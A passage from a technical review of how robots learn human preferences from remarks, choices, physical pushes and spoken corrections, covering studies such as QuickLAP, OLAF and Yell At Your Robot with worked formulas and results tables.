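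Suppose that moving farther from the stove would raise the reward by 2 and moving faster would raise it by 0.5. The model gives an 88% probability that the user prefers the movement farther from the stove to the one shown, and 82% that she prefers it to the faster one. Training adjusts the reward function until the remarks she made become likely. The robot learns from the first loss that distance from the stove is good, and from the second that it matters more than speed.

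The second loss is an instance of Jeon and colleagues' account, which treats all feedback as a choice from a set. Here the set is the stored list, so the robot draws a false conclusion if the user never thought to mention speed.

The method can also go wrong when the user did think of the feature she left out. People tend to comment on whatever is most wrong with the movement in front of them, so a user who cares most about speed will still mention the stove if the robot is already fast. Keeping farther from the stove would improve that movement more than going faster. But a reward function that is a plain weighted sum uses the same weights for every movement, so it would rank distance above speed everywhere. The neural network that Yang and colleagues used can avoid this in principle, because its reward for speed can level off once the robot is fast enough. Tien and colleagues wrote in their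 earlier paper that the method would need a model of how people choose which feature to comment on.

### Tests with simulated users

Each simulated user had a hidden reward function, a weighted sum of features the researchers had designed. For the cube task, these were the height and speed of the arm, its distance from the cube and from a bottle, and how well it lifted the cube. The user compared the movement shown with her ideal one and picked a feature to comment on. She was more likely to pick a feature where she had more to gain. She then said a random sentence about that feature from a list of 629, most written by GPT-3.5. When making choices instead, she picked one of two random movements with Bradley–Terry probabilities.

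In both tasks, the robot learned to predict the user's choices in fewer queries from remarks than from comparisons, and it found a movement she would rate highly sooner. In the simulations by Hirota and colleagues, the comparison-trained robot's top-ranked movement got worse with more queries, although its predictions of her choices kept improving on average.

Using both losses worked better than using either alone, which suggests that the remarks a user chooses not to make carry information. However, the simulation favoured this idea because its users chose what to mention by how much they stood to gain, which is nearly what the second loss assumes.

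### Ten people and a spoon

In the study with people, a robot arm stood in front of a kitchen set with a spoon hanging on the wall above a pan. Its task was to take the spoon without passing over the pan, at whatever speed the user liked. Ten people each taught it with 20 typed remarks and 20 choices, and half started with remarks and half with choices. After every five queries, the robot showed the movement it ranked highest out of 32, and the user rated it from 1 to 5.

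| Users who found the method satisfactory for | Remarks | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Remarks scored 23.9% higher on average than choices in a survey at the end. The survey covered the experience of teaching, such as how quickly the robot adapted and how much the user trusted it, so this figure does not measure how well the robot moved. The ratings of the movements are better evidence of that, and over the whole session they were also higher with remarks, by a statistically significant margin.

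Users took 11.3% less time per query with remarks, even though they had to type them. They watched one movement instead of two, and they didn't have to deliberate over nearly equal pairs. This advantage probably depends on how long an output takes to watch. In the shoe searches by Kovashka and colleagues, where people take in an image at a glance, a remark took slightly longer than a click. Remarks scored lower for convenience, probably because putting a complaint into words takes extra work.

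With remarks, the average rating fell between the fifth query and the tenth. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rating after five queries may have been high by chance, because there were only ten people and their ratings varied a lot. Users may also have been more lenient at that point because they had watched only five movements (with choices, they would have watched ten), or the robot may have given too much weight to the first few remarks. The researchers did not test any of these explanations.

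Hirota and colleagues then let the robot choose which movement to show. It uses the information formula of Bıyık and colleagues, with the user's remark as the answer. The robot looks for a movement that would draw different remarks from users with different reward functions, but a predictable remark from each. To find out whether a user cares more about speed or about the pan, it might show a movement that is both slow and close to the pan, and see which she mentions.

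In simulation, the robot learned faster from carefully chosen queries than from random ones. With ten new participants, choosing the queries raised survey scores by 8.31%, but the difference in ratings of the movements was not statistically significant. Hirota and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant difference to the small set of movements. With only 32 available, 20 random queries cover much the same movements as 20 carefully chosen ones.

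### How much credit the words deserve

The kitchen robot understood only a narrow range of remarks, because its training sentences were all about speed, distance from the pan, or success in picking up the spoon. The instructions to participants gave one example of each: "move faster", "avoid the pan better" and "be more adept at picking up the spoon". The participants therefore knew in advance which remarks the robot could understand.

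With three features and two directions for each, there are six possible remarks, so each can convey at most 2.6 bits. That is more than the one bit a choice can convey, but far less than open language could. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that the robot is limited to objects from its training data and to one feature per remark. They leave remarks that don't specify a change, such as "Be careful around that stove", to future work.

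The participants were also unusual, with an average age of 24 and an average self-rating of 4.1 out of 5 for experience with machine learning. Such people may be better than most at giving a learning system useful feedback.

The choices could also have been stronger, because users chose between random pairs and neither paper tested remarks against well-chosen pairs. Better ways of collecting choices can make a large difference. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), expert users spent 21 minutes each with an ordinary pairwise interface and one for comparing whole groups of robot behaviours. The group interface led to 60.9% more reward on average and did better in seven of ten sessions, though users found the pairwise one easier to use. An improvement of that size might close much of the gap between choices and remarks.

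A study of a very different group of users gives some support to the finding that remarks save effort. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis how an assistive robot should behave while fetching things in a kitchen. The participants watched videos and commented freely, and a language model turned their comments into rules for the robot's speed, its distance from the user and how often it gave notifications. This took about six minutes.

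A full set of choices would have required 153 comparisons. Participants had completed about 41 when the researchers stopped the session at 30 minutes, and the workload they reported was much higher than for remarks. This design is a weak version of choosing, because participants were asked to compare every pair, even those whose answers the robot could predict. Shankar and colleagues also did not compare the resulting behaviours, so their study is evidence that remarks take less effort, but not that they are more accurate. A plain questionnaire took only four minutes, which suggests that designers can simply ask about each setting when they already know the few that matter.

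### What people leave unsaid

The participants in the kitchen knew what kind of remark to make. In Sumers and colleagues' game with coloured shapes, teachers could see what each object was worth and type whatever they liked after each of ten rounds.

The researchers first recorded 104 pairs of people playing, with teachers free to choose what to say. Teachers praised or criticised what the learner had just done in 63% of rounds, described the value of features in 34%, and gave corrections, saying what the learner should have done, in only 6%. They tended to start with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved.

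Three programs later took the learner's place. One was a neural network trained on the recorded games to predict the teacher's values directly. The other two, the "literal" and "pragmatic" programs, handled all three kinds of message in the same way. They worked out which features a message was about and how positive it was. "Good job" refers to the features of the objects just collected, "top left would have been better" to those of the objects in that corner, and "yellow is bad" only to yellow. They then fitted a weight for each feature so that the weights explained the tone of the messages:

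$$\text{tone} \approx f \cdot w$$

Here f lists the features that a message refers to, and w holds their estimated values to the teacher.

After each message, the "pragmatic" program made a second update that marked down every unmentioned feature, as if the teacher had strongly criticised it. This rule is crude, because after "yellow is bad" it marks down pink and blue as well. Yet it helped even when the researchers replayed the recorded messages from the human pairs, so that both programs received the same words. The literal program reached 30.6% of the highest possible score, and the pragmatic program reached 38.2%.

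In another test, the programs learned from messages by many different teachers and then played 100 new levels. With descriptions alone, the literal program scored 40.6% and the pragmatic one 58.2%. The second update helped most with descriptions, probably because a teacher who lists what matters would likely have included anything else that did, while a message like "Good job" doesn't list anything.

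The meaning of silence also depends on the speaker's goal. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) replaced the crude rule with a model of the speaker. They assume she picks the words that will earn the listener the most reward over a certain number of future decisions. The listener then infers what she values from her words, as in the rational speech acts model.

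In their example, an expert teaches a beginner to gather mushrooms. If she is thinking only of the patch in front of them, she talks about the mushrooms growing there, so her silence about green ones means little. If she is preparing the beginner to forage alone, she mentions whatever matters most in general, so the same silence suggests that green is not very important.

A listener that misjudges a speaker's aim draws the wrong conclusion from her words. In simulations for *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), a listener that assumed the speaker was looking further ahead than she was did worse than one that took her words literally. A listener that stayed uncertain about how far ahead she was looking inferred less from each message but avoided this error.

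### Adding words to a choice

Users can also give both a choice and an explanation. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the user picks the better of two mushrooms, says which is better on each feature, and describes the features that mattered to her decision. The system assumes that any feature she leaves out was irrelevant to that decision, and uses this to create new training examples.

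If the mushrooms differ in all six features and she mentions only colour, the system can swap the other five between them in any combination and assume that her choice would stay the same. One answer therefore yields 2⁵ = 32 labelled pairs. Each value of an unmentioned feature belongs to the chosen mushroom in exactly half of these pairs, so the system learns to give that feature little weight. Mentioning three features yields eight pairs, and mentioning all six leaves nothing to swap.

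With simulated users, the full method learned accurate reward functions from fewer pairs than choices alone, especially when only one of the six features mattered. Both the feature-level answers and the swapping contributed. The method also beat choices alone on flight bookings, using descriptions that people had written for Lin and colleagues. GPT-4 picked out the features mentioned in those descriptions.

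Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people and divided them into three groups of 12. One group only chose between mushrooms, another also compared them feature by feature, and the third also described which features mattered. The descriptions again led to more accurate reward functions.

The results on effort are harder to interpret. People who compared features without describing them took significantly longer than those who only made choices, and were more frustrated. Those who also gave descriptions showed no significant increase in time or frustration. It is odd that adding a task would make the work less of a burden, so chance differences between small groups may explain part of this. The participants also had an easier job than most users. The researchers gave them a scoring rule and trained them to apply it, so they knew exactly which features mattered and by how much.

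Words can show which feature a user cares about when choices alone cannot. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, consider a robot that should pick up the larger of two cubes. If the larger cube is red in every training pair, "larger" and "red" explain all the user's choices equally well. More pairs of the same kind would not separate the two explanations, but the sentence "the cube is larger" does.

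Their system turns both the movement and the reason into lists of numbers, φ and ψ, and splits the movement's list in two:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

The first part lies along the direction of the reason, and the second contains everything else. Training requires the first part to explain the user's choice. In the stricter of two versions, training also pushes the second part to give both movements the same reward, so that colour can't explain the choice.

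The researchers then swapped the colours, so that the larger cube was blue. A robot trained on choices alone to pick up the cube, working from camera images, preferred the right movement in 17% of pairs. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the robot had clearly learned to go by colour. An adapted version of the method by Peng and colleagues reached 29%, and the stricter version of the new method reached 71%.

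In a version without camera images, the new method reached 91%, while systems without it barely improved when given 2,000 choices per task instead of 200. With reasons for only a quarter of the choices, the result was 78%, compared with 54% for choices alone. A computer generated the reasons, which were always correct, and Hwang and colleagues have not tested the method with people or on a real robot.

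In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used real robots. Users watched two movements, named the criteria that seemed relevant, such as speed or hygiene, and picked the better movement on each. When a robot was learning to put toast on a plate, for example, one movement might use its fingers instead of the spatula, while another might use the spatula but drop the toast. It is easy to say which is more hygienic even though it is hard to say which is better overall. For this task, users gave 1,477 answers about 295 pairs of movements, under 41 different labels.

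Across four tasks, robots trained this way did better than those trained with the next-best method by an average of 38 percentage points. Each answer took about half as long as a single overall choice, because users watched the videos once and then answered several questions about them. But a pair with five questions would still take roughly two and a half times as long as a pair with a single overall choice.

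The number of answers does not explain the whole advantage. In two simulated tasks, Torne and colleagues also trained a robot on a matching number of overall choices, and named criteria still did better. The difference was small when the robot had to put two objects into the right containers, with success rates of 84% for named criteria and 79% for overall choices. In the other task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but all the fast movements in its initial data went to the left-hand peg. Separate scores for speed and for the choice of peg let the robot combine fast movement with the correct peg, and its throughput was 63% higher than with overall choices.

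## What words add to a physical correction

People often correct a machine by hand while it is moving. Suppose a semi-autonomous car drifts towards a traffic cone at the edge of its lane, and the driver nudges the steering wheel. The nudge moves the car away from the cone, but also towards the middle of the lane and perhaps closer to a puddle. The car can measure these changes, but the nudge alone doesn't show which of them the driver wanted. Adding a few words, such as "stay away from the cones", can make that clear.

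### Learning from pushes alone

Robots that work near people have usually treated a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, a common method, a robot arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. If the robot is carrying a mug too high above a table, someone has to hold the arm down for the whole trip. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that people push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence about the reward function.

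Their robot scores a path by a weighted sum of features, such as closeness to the table, and starts with the wrong weights. A push moves the arm at a single moment, so the robot first estimates the whole path the person had in mind. It does this by bending its planned path smoothly through the new position. Then it compares the features of the two paths and updates its weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\big(\Phi_{\text{bent}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}}\big)$$

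Here θ holds the weights, Φ holds each path's feature values, and α sets the step size. If the bent path runs closer to the table, the weight on staying close to the table goes up. The robot replans at once, so it carries the mug lower for the rest of the trip.

The formula comes from a model in which people push towards paths they value more but try to avoid effort. Under this formula, a push works much like a comparison, since choosing the bent path over the planned one would move the weights in the same direction. With a push, though, the person creates the better option herself, so the robot doesn't have to find a good pair to show her.

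Ten people tested the method on a real robot arm that carried a cup. They had to keep the cup upright, bring it closer to the table or steer it away from a laptop. They pushed with less force and for less time with the learning robot than with one that sprang back. The cup also stayed closer to their assigned path. They rated the learning robot 5.1 out of 7 for understanding what they wanted, compared with 1.7 for the other robot.

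Ambiguity did not show up in these tasks because the robot had only one weight to learn in each. Bajcsy and colleagues warned that with more features, a robot would have to work out which one the person was trying to correct. Suppose the nudge in the car example raises the cone feature by 0.6 and the lane feature by 0.5. With α equal to 1, the weights rise by the same amounts, so the car learns almost as much about staying centred as about avoiding cones. If the next cone stands near the middle of a lane, the extra weight on staying centred would pull the car towards it.

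### Guessing which feature the person meant

Without words, a robot has to guess which features a person meant to correct. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) tested a simple rule in which the robot updates only the feature that the push changed most. The study simulated a person who wants a robot to carry coffee closer to the table but also tends to pull the arm towards her own body. A robot that updated every feature learned from these accidental pulls, so she had to correct what it had learned. She corrected this robot at 5.24 moments per task on average, compared with 3.56 for a robot that updated one feature at a time. When the simulated person made no such mistakes, the two robots did equally well.

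The results were mixed when 12 people taught a real robot arm. If both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, the one-feature rule led to more accurate weights. If only the height was wrong, the rule protected the angle from accidental changes, but the robot learned the height less accurately. In both tasks the rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. The rule didn't significantly reduce the time or force they used.

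The rule barely works in the car example. The cone feature changed by 0.6 and the lane feature by 0.5, so a slightly different nudge would have taught the car only about lanes. The size of each change depends on the road as well as on what the driver wants. When a cone stands right beside the lane, she can hardly avoid it without also changing the lane feature.

### Combining a push with a sentence

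In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2026) let the driver speak while she steers. A language model, GPT-4o, reads a transcript of what she said, together with a list of how much her push changed each feature. It produces three things:

- The attention mask marks each feature as relevant to her words (1) or not (0).
- The shift, μ, is the change in each feature's weight that her words suggest.
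- The confidence, between 0 and 1, is how sure the language model is about each shift.

The mask sets how firmly the system holds on to a feature's current weight. This firmness is called the prior precision, Λ. It is low for relevant features, so their weights can move, and high for the others. The confidence sets a variance, σ², which is small when the language model is sure. For each feature, the system then looks for the change in weight, d, that maximises

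$$d\,\Delta\Phi \;-\; \frac{\Lambda}{2}\,d^2 \;-\; \frac{(\mu - d)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where ΔΦ is the push effect, the amount by which the push changed the feature. The first term favours moving the weight in the direction of the push. The second penalises any move away from the current weight, and the third penalises any departure from what the words suggest. Setting the slope to zero gives the update:

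$$d = \frac{\sigma^2\,\Delta\Phi + \mu}{\Lambda\sigma^2 + 1}$$

This is a weighted average of two changes. The push alone would change the weight by ΔΦ/Λ, and the words alone would change it by μ. The first change counts in proportion to Λ and the second in proportion to 1/σ², so the words count for more when the estimate from them is more certain.

The table applies the formula to the nudge around the cone, with invented numbers for the language model's output.

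| Feature and words | Push effect | Prior precision | Shift | Variance | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone, "Stay away from the cones" | 0.6 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.87 |
| Cone, "Stay away" | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.59 |
| Lane, not mentioned | 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0.005 |

The specific sentence has ten times the weight of the push, so the result is close to the 2.0 the sentence suggests. With the vague sentence, the weights are reversed. The result is 0.59, almost the same as the 0.6 from the push alone, and the push accounts for about 0.55 of it.

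The push alone would have raised the lane weight by 0.5, but the mask keeps it almost unchanged because the driver said nothing about lanes. Sumers and colleagues' "pragmatic" learner would have lowered the weight instead. If the driver already cares about staying centred, QuickLAP's approach is safer, because the car keeps what it has learned about lanes. "Stay away" may still be ambiguous, since the mask could mark both the cone and a nearby puddle as relevant.

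The real settings are stricter than the ones in the table. The appendix to the 2025 preprint of *QuickLAP* gives a prior precision of about a million for an unmentioned feature, so the feature's weight is effectively frozen for that correction. If the language model wrongly leaves a feature out, the car can't learn about it from the push either. The driver would have to correct the car again, and that would help only if the new mask included the feature.

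The system also limits each shift to five times the effect of the push, to prevent unstable jumps, so words can't change the weight of a feature that the push didn't affect. If the driver steers around a cone without braking and says "and slow down", the limit on the speed shift is zero, and her words don't change the weight on speed.

### Why words alone looked sufficient in simulation

Abi Nader and colleagues first tested the method with simulated people. They compared it with pushes alone, pushes filtered by the mask, and a "language only" version that leaves the push out of the formula. They measured error as the squared difference between the learned and true weights, after putting both on the same scale.

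In one task, a robot arm had to move away from its goal to carry a block around an obstacle. The error was 0.102 with pushes alone, 0.100 with the mask, 0.043 with language only, and 0.044 with the full method. Knowing which feature the person meant therefore hardly helped in this task. Nearly all the improvement came from the language model's estimate of how much the weights should change.

The driving tests used four scenes of increasing complexity. After four corrections, the errors were as follows.

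| Scene | Pushes alone | Pushes with mask | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, a cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Two lanes, a cone and a puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Three lanes, with another car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Four lanes, with several cars, cones and puddles | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The reduction in error of over 70% given in the paper's abstract holds for only the two simpler driving scenes. In the other two, the full method reduced the error by 23% and 35% compared with pushes alone. One likely reason is that the simulated driver's remarks were all meant to be about cones. In the busier scenes she cared even more about keeping away from other cars, and the system learned nothing about that from her remarks.

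Her six remarks ranged from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone". Averaged over the scenes, the error was 0.51 for pushes alone, 0.28 with the vaguest remark and 0.17 with the most specific. Although "Be careful" doesn't mention anything on the road, it nearly halved the error because the language model was also given how the push had changed each feature, so it could infer what she was being careful about. When the researchers withheld that information, the error rose considerably because the model could no longer interpret the vague remarks.

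Despite its name, the language-only version also saw the push. It performed about as well as the full method, with an error of 0.20 in the busiest scene compared with the full method's 0.21. This shows that the language model could largely replace the formula when it got clean information. The simulated pushes came from a planner that used the driver's true weights, and most of the remarks pointed to a feature on the system's list. Abi Nader and colleagues didn't test words without a push, so these results don't show that a driver could correct the car with words alone.

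The same design may count the push twice. The language model receives the push as input before it proposes a shift, and the formula then adds the push again as if it were separate evidence. If the push is misleading, it may introduce error through both the proposed shift and the formula.

### Fifteen drivers

Real people's speech was less convenient to learn from. Abi Nader and colleagues asked 15 non-experts to teach a simulated car with a gaming steering wheel and a microphone. The participants first saw how the car was supposed to drive, then corrected it by steering and speaking, and finally watched what it had learned. Each person tried three methods, each in a different scene.

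| Method | Error | Average rank (3 is best) | "Understood me" (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes alone | 0.58 | 1.67 | 2.03 |
| Language only | 0.57 | 1.80 | 3.40 |
| Both | 0.46 | 2.53 | 3.83 |

The full method had a significantly lower error than either of the others, and people ranked it higher. But its error was only about 21% lower than with pushes alone, a much smaller reduction than in the simpler simulated scenes. People didn't find the full method significantly easier to use or more predictable, and its average ratings were below the middle of the scale even for understanding. This is good evidence that words and pushes work better together, but the system was still some way from satisfying its users.

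Language lost its advantage only because ordinary drivers described manoeuvres, such as "move to the right lane". The car had no feature for being in the right lane. Its features covered speed, staying centred in a lane, staying on the road, and distance from cones, cars and puddles. A driver who asks for the right lane may want to avoid a cone in the left one without mentioning it.

The invented numbers from earlier show why the push matters in such cases. Without the push, "Stay away from the cones" would still raise the cone weight by 1.82, almost as much as the full 1.87, but "Stay away" would raise it by only 0.05 instead of 0.59. When the words are unclear, the full method can fall back on the push, while the language-only version learns almost nothing. An earlier pilot, in which 12 expert users taught a simulated robot arm, fits this explanation. The two versions had similar errors,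 perhaps because experts know what kind of remark a robot can use.

One driver said "stay away" from an obstacle while mistakenly steering towards it. Pushes alone would have taught the car to get closer. Abi Nader and colleagues report that the full method avoided this mistake, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the push effect is −0.6. If the language model outputs a shift of 2.0 with a variance of 0.1, the cone weight correctly rises by 1.76. If it interprets the remark as vague and outputs a shift of 0.5 with a variance of 10, the weight falls by 0.5. The outcome depends on the language model's confidence, which the researchers assume is reasonably accurate but did not check. They also didn't test contradictory feedback systematically.

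The formula has no matching measure of confidence in the push. It gives clumsy steering the same weight as deliberate steering, and only confident words can override the clumsy steering. The push could help with unclear speech, though. When another driver mispronounced "cone" as "coin", the language model inferred the right word because there was a cone on the road and no coin.

Speech also takes time to process. Recording took about a second, transcription took one to two seconds, and each of the two language model calls took 0.4 to 1.5 seconds. The total is 2.8 to 6 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels roughly 40 to 80 metres. Abi Nader and colleagues expect that smaller models running in parallel could bring the delay below a second.

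### When the feature is missing from the list

No setting of the weights can express a preference about something the robot doesn't measure. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that uses corrections in words to change the features themselves. If a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add distance from the laptop as a new feature and write the code that measures it. It can also broaden an existing feature or remove one that doesn't matter. FLEX then learns the weights from demonstrations.

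A simulated test that called for all three kinds of edit was scored on a scale from 0% for the worst possible path to 100% for the best. FLEX scored 99%, and a system that could only add features scored 69%. Twelve people who typed corrections to a simulated arm also rated FLEX higher than the add-only system for understanding their intent.

FLEX uses words only to decide which features matter, not how much they matter. "Stay *even further* away from the laptop" would have no effect on the weight if the laptop was already on the list. QuickLAP can act on "even further", but only for features that its designers thought of.

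A robot can also speak first. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot tells the user which feature it is unsure about and then asks for a demonstration. This is meant to help people give more useful demonstrations, since they don't have to work out the robot's misunderstanding by watching it move.

### What the moment of intervention reveals

The timing of a push can also help explain it. Suppose a driver lets the car pass close to two puddles and grabs the wheel only at the first cone. Even if she says nothing, her timing suggests she cares more about cones. The update from pushes alone misses this because it doesn't use the stretches of road where she didn't intervene.

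Two studies have examined timing with data from 120 people who each supervised a robot arm for an hour. The arm had to put shapes into holes of the matching colour, and it sometimes headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one. People could grab it at any time. They believed it was learning from them, but it was following a fixed plan, so the researchers could control which mistakes the participants saw.

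Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tried to infer where a person wanted the shape to go. At the start of a correction, the robot could use where the person grabbed it and the direction of the first movement. Adding the correction's timing made the estimate more accurate, which could let a robot start helping before the person has finished. The benefit disappeared when the researchers included corrections from the last tenth of the motion, when the arm was close to the hole. Timing also didn't help once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm almost exactly where the shape belonged.

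Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turned the corrections into pairwise preferences. They used 876 corrections that people made before the arm had completed 90% of its planned motion. Each one produced two kinds of pairs:

- For how people intervened, the researchers marked 30 evenly spaced points on the corrected path and 30 on the path the robot would otherwise have taken. At each point, they assumed that the person preferred the corrected path.
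- For when people intervened, they assumed that the robot's behaviour had been getting steadily worse until the person stepped in. Each moment before the intervention was therefore better than the next.

The researchers trained a separate neural network on each kind of pair to score the robot's behaviour. Nobody can observe a person's true scores, so they tested how well the networks could infer where the shape should go and predict how soon the person would intervene.

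Pairs based on how people intervened were particularly useful for inferring the goal, and pairs based on when they intervened were best for predicting the next intervention. A system that used both networks had the lowest error in inferring the goal and was a close second in predicting the next intervention. It did significantly better on both tasks than an adapted version of MILE, an earlier method that also learns from timing. But it wasn't significantly better than the best single kind of pair on either task. The main benefit of combining the networks is that one system can do both tasks well. The combined system also worked about equally well for people whose corrections it hadn't seen in training.

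The study also shows how much information a system can lose by treating a correction as a single comparison. In preliminary tests, when the researchers recorded only that the corrected path as a whole was better than the planned one, the average error in inferring the goal was 0.70, on a scale where zero is a perfect match. When they used the same corrections but made 30 comparisons along the two paths, the average error was 0.07. The 0.70 figure varied a lot between runs, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

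The assumption that behaviour gets steadily worse is a simplification, since a robot might do well for a while before it goes wrong. Wang and Fitzgerald tried a version in which the scores rise to a peak and then fall, but it did worse on both tasks, possibly because the system had to guess where the peak was. To check that the order of events mattered, they shuffled the scores leading up to each intervention. This made predictions of when people would intervene significantly worse for five of the six methods they compared, including the combined one.

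Neither study included speech, and Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used the learned scores to control a robot. The task also had only one correct place for each shape, so it didn't test whether timing can separate two features that change together, such as distance from a cone and position in a lane.

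## Spoken corrections that change what a robot does next time

The kitchen robot and the semi-autonomous car used corrections to estimate a reward function. Many newer robots don't have one and instead run on a policy, a neural network that takes in camera images and chooses the next movement. They learn the policy by imitating recordings of people operating the robot by remote control. For these robots, a correction can serve as a new training example. A person who says "you should have moved left" supplies the right action for that moment, and retraining on it makes the robot more likely to move left next time.

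### Turning a remark into an action

A correction like "move left" has to be translated before a robot's motors can act on it. In *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 for this. In their system, OLAF, a user watches the robot, stops it when it goes wrong and types what it should have done. For example, if the robot reaches too far to the right while trying to put tomato sauce in a basket, the user stops it and tells it to move to its left.

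People usually take one or two seconds to notice a mistake, so OLAF treats the robot's actions just before the stop as wrong. GPT-4 receives the remark, a description of the task, and the numerical positions of the robot and the objects. It picks the best of several small movements, such as a step to the left or a step down, and OLAF adds that movement to each suspect action. Liu and colleagues call this relabelling because only the action attached to the recorded situation changes. The robot then retrains on the relabelled recordings and its original demonstrations.

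Relabelling ties the new action to the camera images from that moment, so the robot can learn when to move left. Storing the remark and repeating it to the robot every time would be simpler, but "move to the left" is bad advice when the sauce is on the right.

For each of four simulated tasks, the robot started from 50 demonstrations and then made 100 supervised attempts. The table shows its average success after retraining.

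| What the robot learned from its attempts | Average success |
|---|---|
| Its own actions, unchanged | 46.0% |
| Actions relabelled by GPT-4 without a remark | 55.4% |
| Actions relabelled with a short remark ("Move closer to the cup") | 57.4% |
| Actions relabelled with a detailed remark that gives a direction | 63.8% |

More than half of the 17.8-point gain came without any remark. GPT-4 could often work out the right movement from the positions alone, and the user had already shown which actions to change by pressing stop. Short remarks added only two points, probably because GPT-4 already had the cup's position. Detailed remarks added 8.4 points. These remarks all came from one computer science student with no robotics experience, so other users might do better or worse.

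In the same experiments, a researcher also took over by remote control after stopping the robot, and the robot learned more from these corrections than from spoken ones. A robot that only imitated recordings of these sessions, with no remarks, averaged 81.3%. Sirius, an earlier method that gives more weight to the person's actions and less to the moments before a takeover, reached 87.4%. Adding OLAF's relabelling raised that to only 88.3%. Spoken corrections are therefore most useful here when nobody can take the controls.

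OLAF's results look better on a real robot arm, where success rose from 35% to 74% on one task and from 53% to 71% on another. Both versions of the robot also learned from takeovers, but the weaker one had nothing to stop it from imitating its own mistakes. If it dropped a can and a person helped it recover, it learned the drop as well as the recovery.

### Turning a remark into a command

A robot that already understands commands doesn't need this translation. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave a two-armed robot two policies. The low-level policy moves the arms to carry out a command in words, such as "pick up the sponge". The high-level policy uses camera images from the last few seconds to issue a new command every four seconds.

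A user who sees a mistake says "stop" and then gives a command, such as "move to the left". Her command replaces the one from the high-level policy, and the arms follow it at once. The system saves her words with the camera images from that moment and the two seconds before it. Later, the high-level policy is retrained on these examples and the original data, so it learns to issue the same command in similar situations. The low-level policy doesn't change.

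Most of the work goes into the low-level policy. For a bag-packing task, operators recorded 1,170 sessions by remote control, saying each step aloud before doing it, which produced about 41,500 short segments with 1,054 different commands. They pressed one foot pedal for ordinary instructions and another for corrections, so the researchers could delete the segment before each correction and keep the robot from imitating the error. The spoken corrections used for retraining equaled only 4% to 11% of the original number of segments, and nobody had to operate the arms to provide them.

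Shi and colleagues tested the robot on three tasks:

- It packed a marker pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small ziploc bag.
- It scooped ingredients such as nuts and banana chips into a bag to make trail mix.
- It picked up a plate and a sponge and wiped 12 sticky gummy bears off the plate.

Retraining raised success by about 20 percentage points over the original policy. The researchers ran 20 trials of each method, so this gain is about four more successes. They also made several comparisons to find out which parts of the system mattered.

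| Comparison | What it isolates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Live spoken corrections against none | Whether better commands help the arms | 15 to 50 points better, depending on the stage of the task |
| High-level policy after retraining against before | Whether the robot improves without further help | 15 to 45 points better |
| Fixed script of commands against the original high-level policy | Whether the robot has to react to what happens | Up to 30 points worse |
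| GPT-4V as the high-level policy | Whether general knowledge is enough | Poor, with frequent errors about where objects were |
| Code numbers instead of words for commands | Whether the meaning of the words helps | Worse |
| One policy with no commands | Whether splitting the work helps | Usually worse (25% against 65% for the first item in the bag) |

Retraining mainly taught the robot when to use skills it already had. The original recordings contained many corrective movements, but the high-level policy rarely selected them. After retraining, it had the robot open its gripper wider before trying again to grasp something. The study didn't compare spoken corrections with corrections by hand or with choices between two attempts, so it doesn't show which teaches a robot fastest.

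### Understanding a correction and being able to follow it

A person who corrects the robot live is close to an ideal high-level policy, but live corrections were far from perfect and scored only a little higher than the retrained robot. Shi and colleagues conclude that further improvement has to come from the low-level policy, because a good command doesn't help if the arms can't carry it out. During development, operators recorded demonstrations of corrections they wished they could give. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) calls this need for custom data a drawback of the approach.

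A robot can fail to follow a correction because it doesn't connect the words with the right behaviour, or because it can't perform that behaviour. The two failures can look the same to the user, but rewording the correction can help only with the first.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example of the first. It comes from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company that builds vision-language-action models, which are large networks that take in images and an instruction and output movements. In the training data, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the researchers asked for the reverse, the company's earlier models struggled, although they could handle both kinds of object, so the problem was in following the words. The new model, π0.7, did much better.

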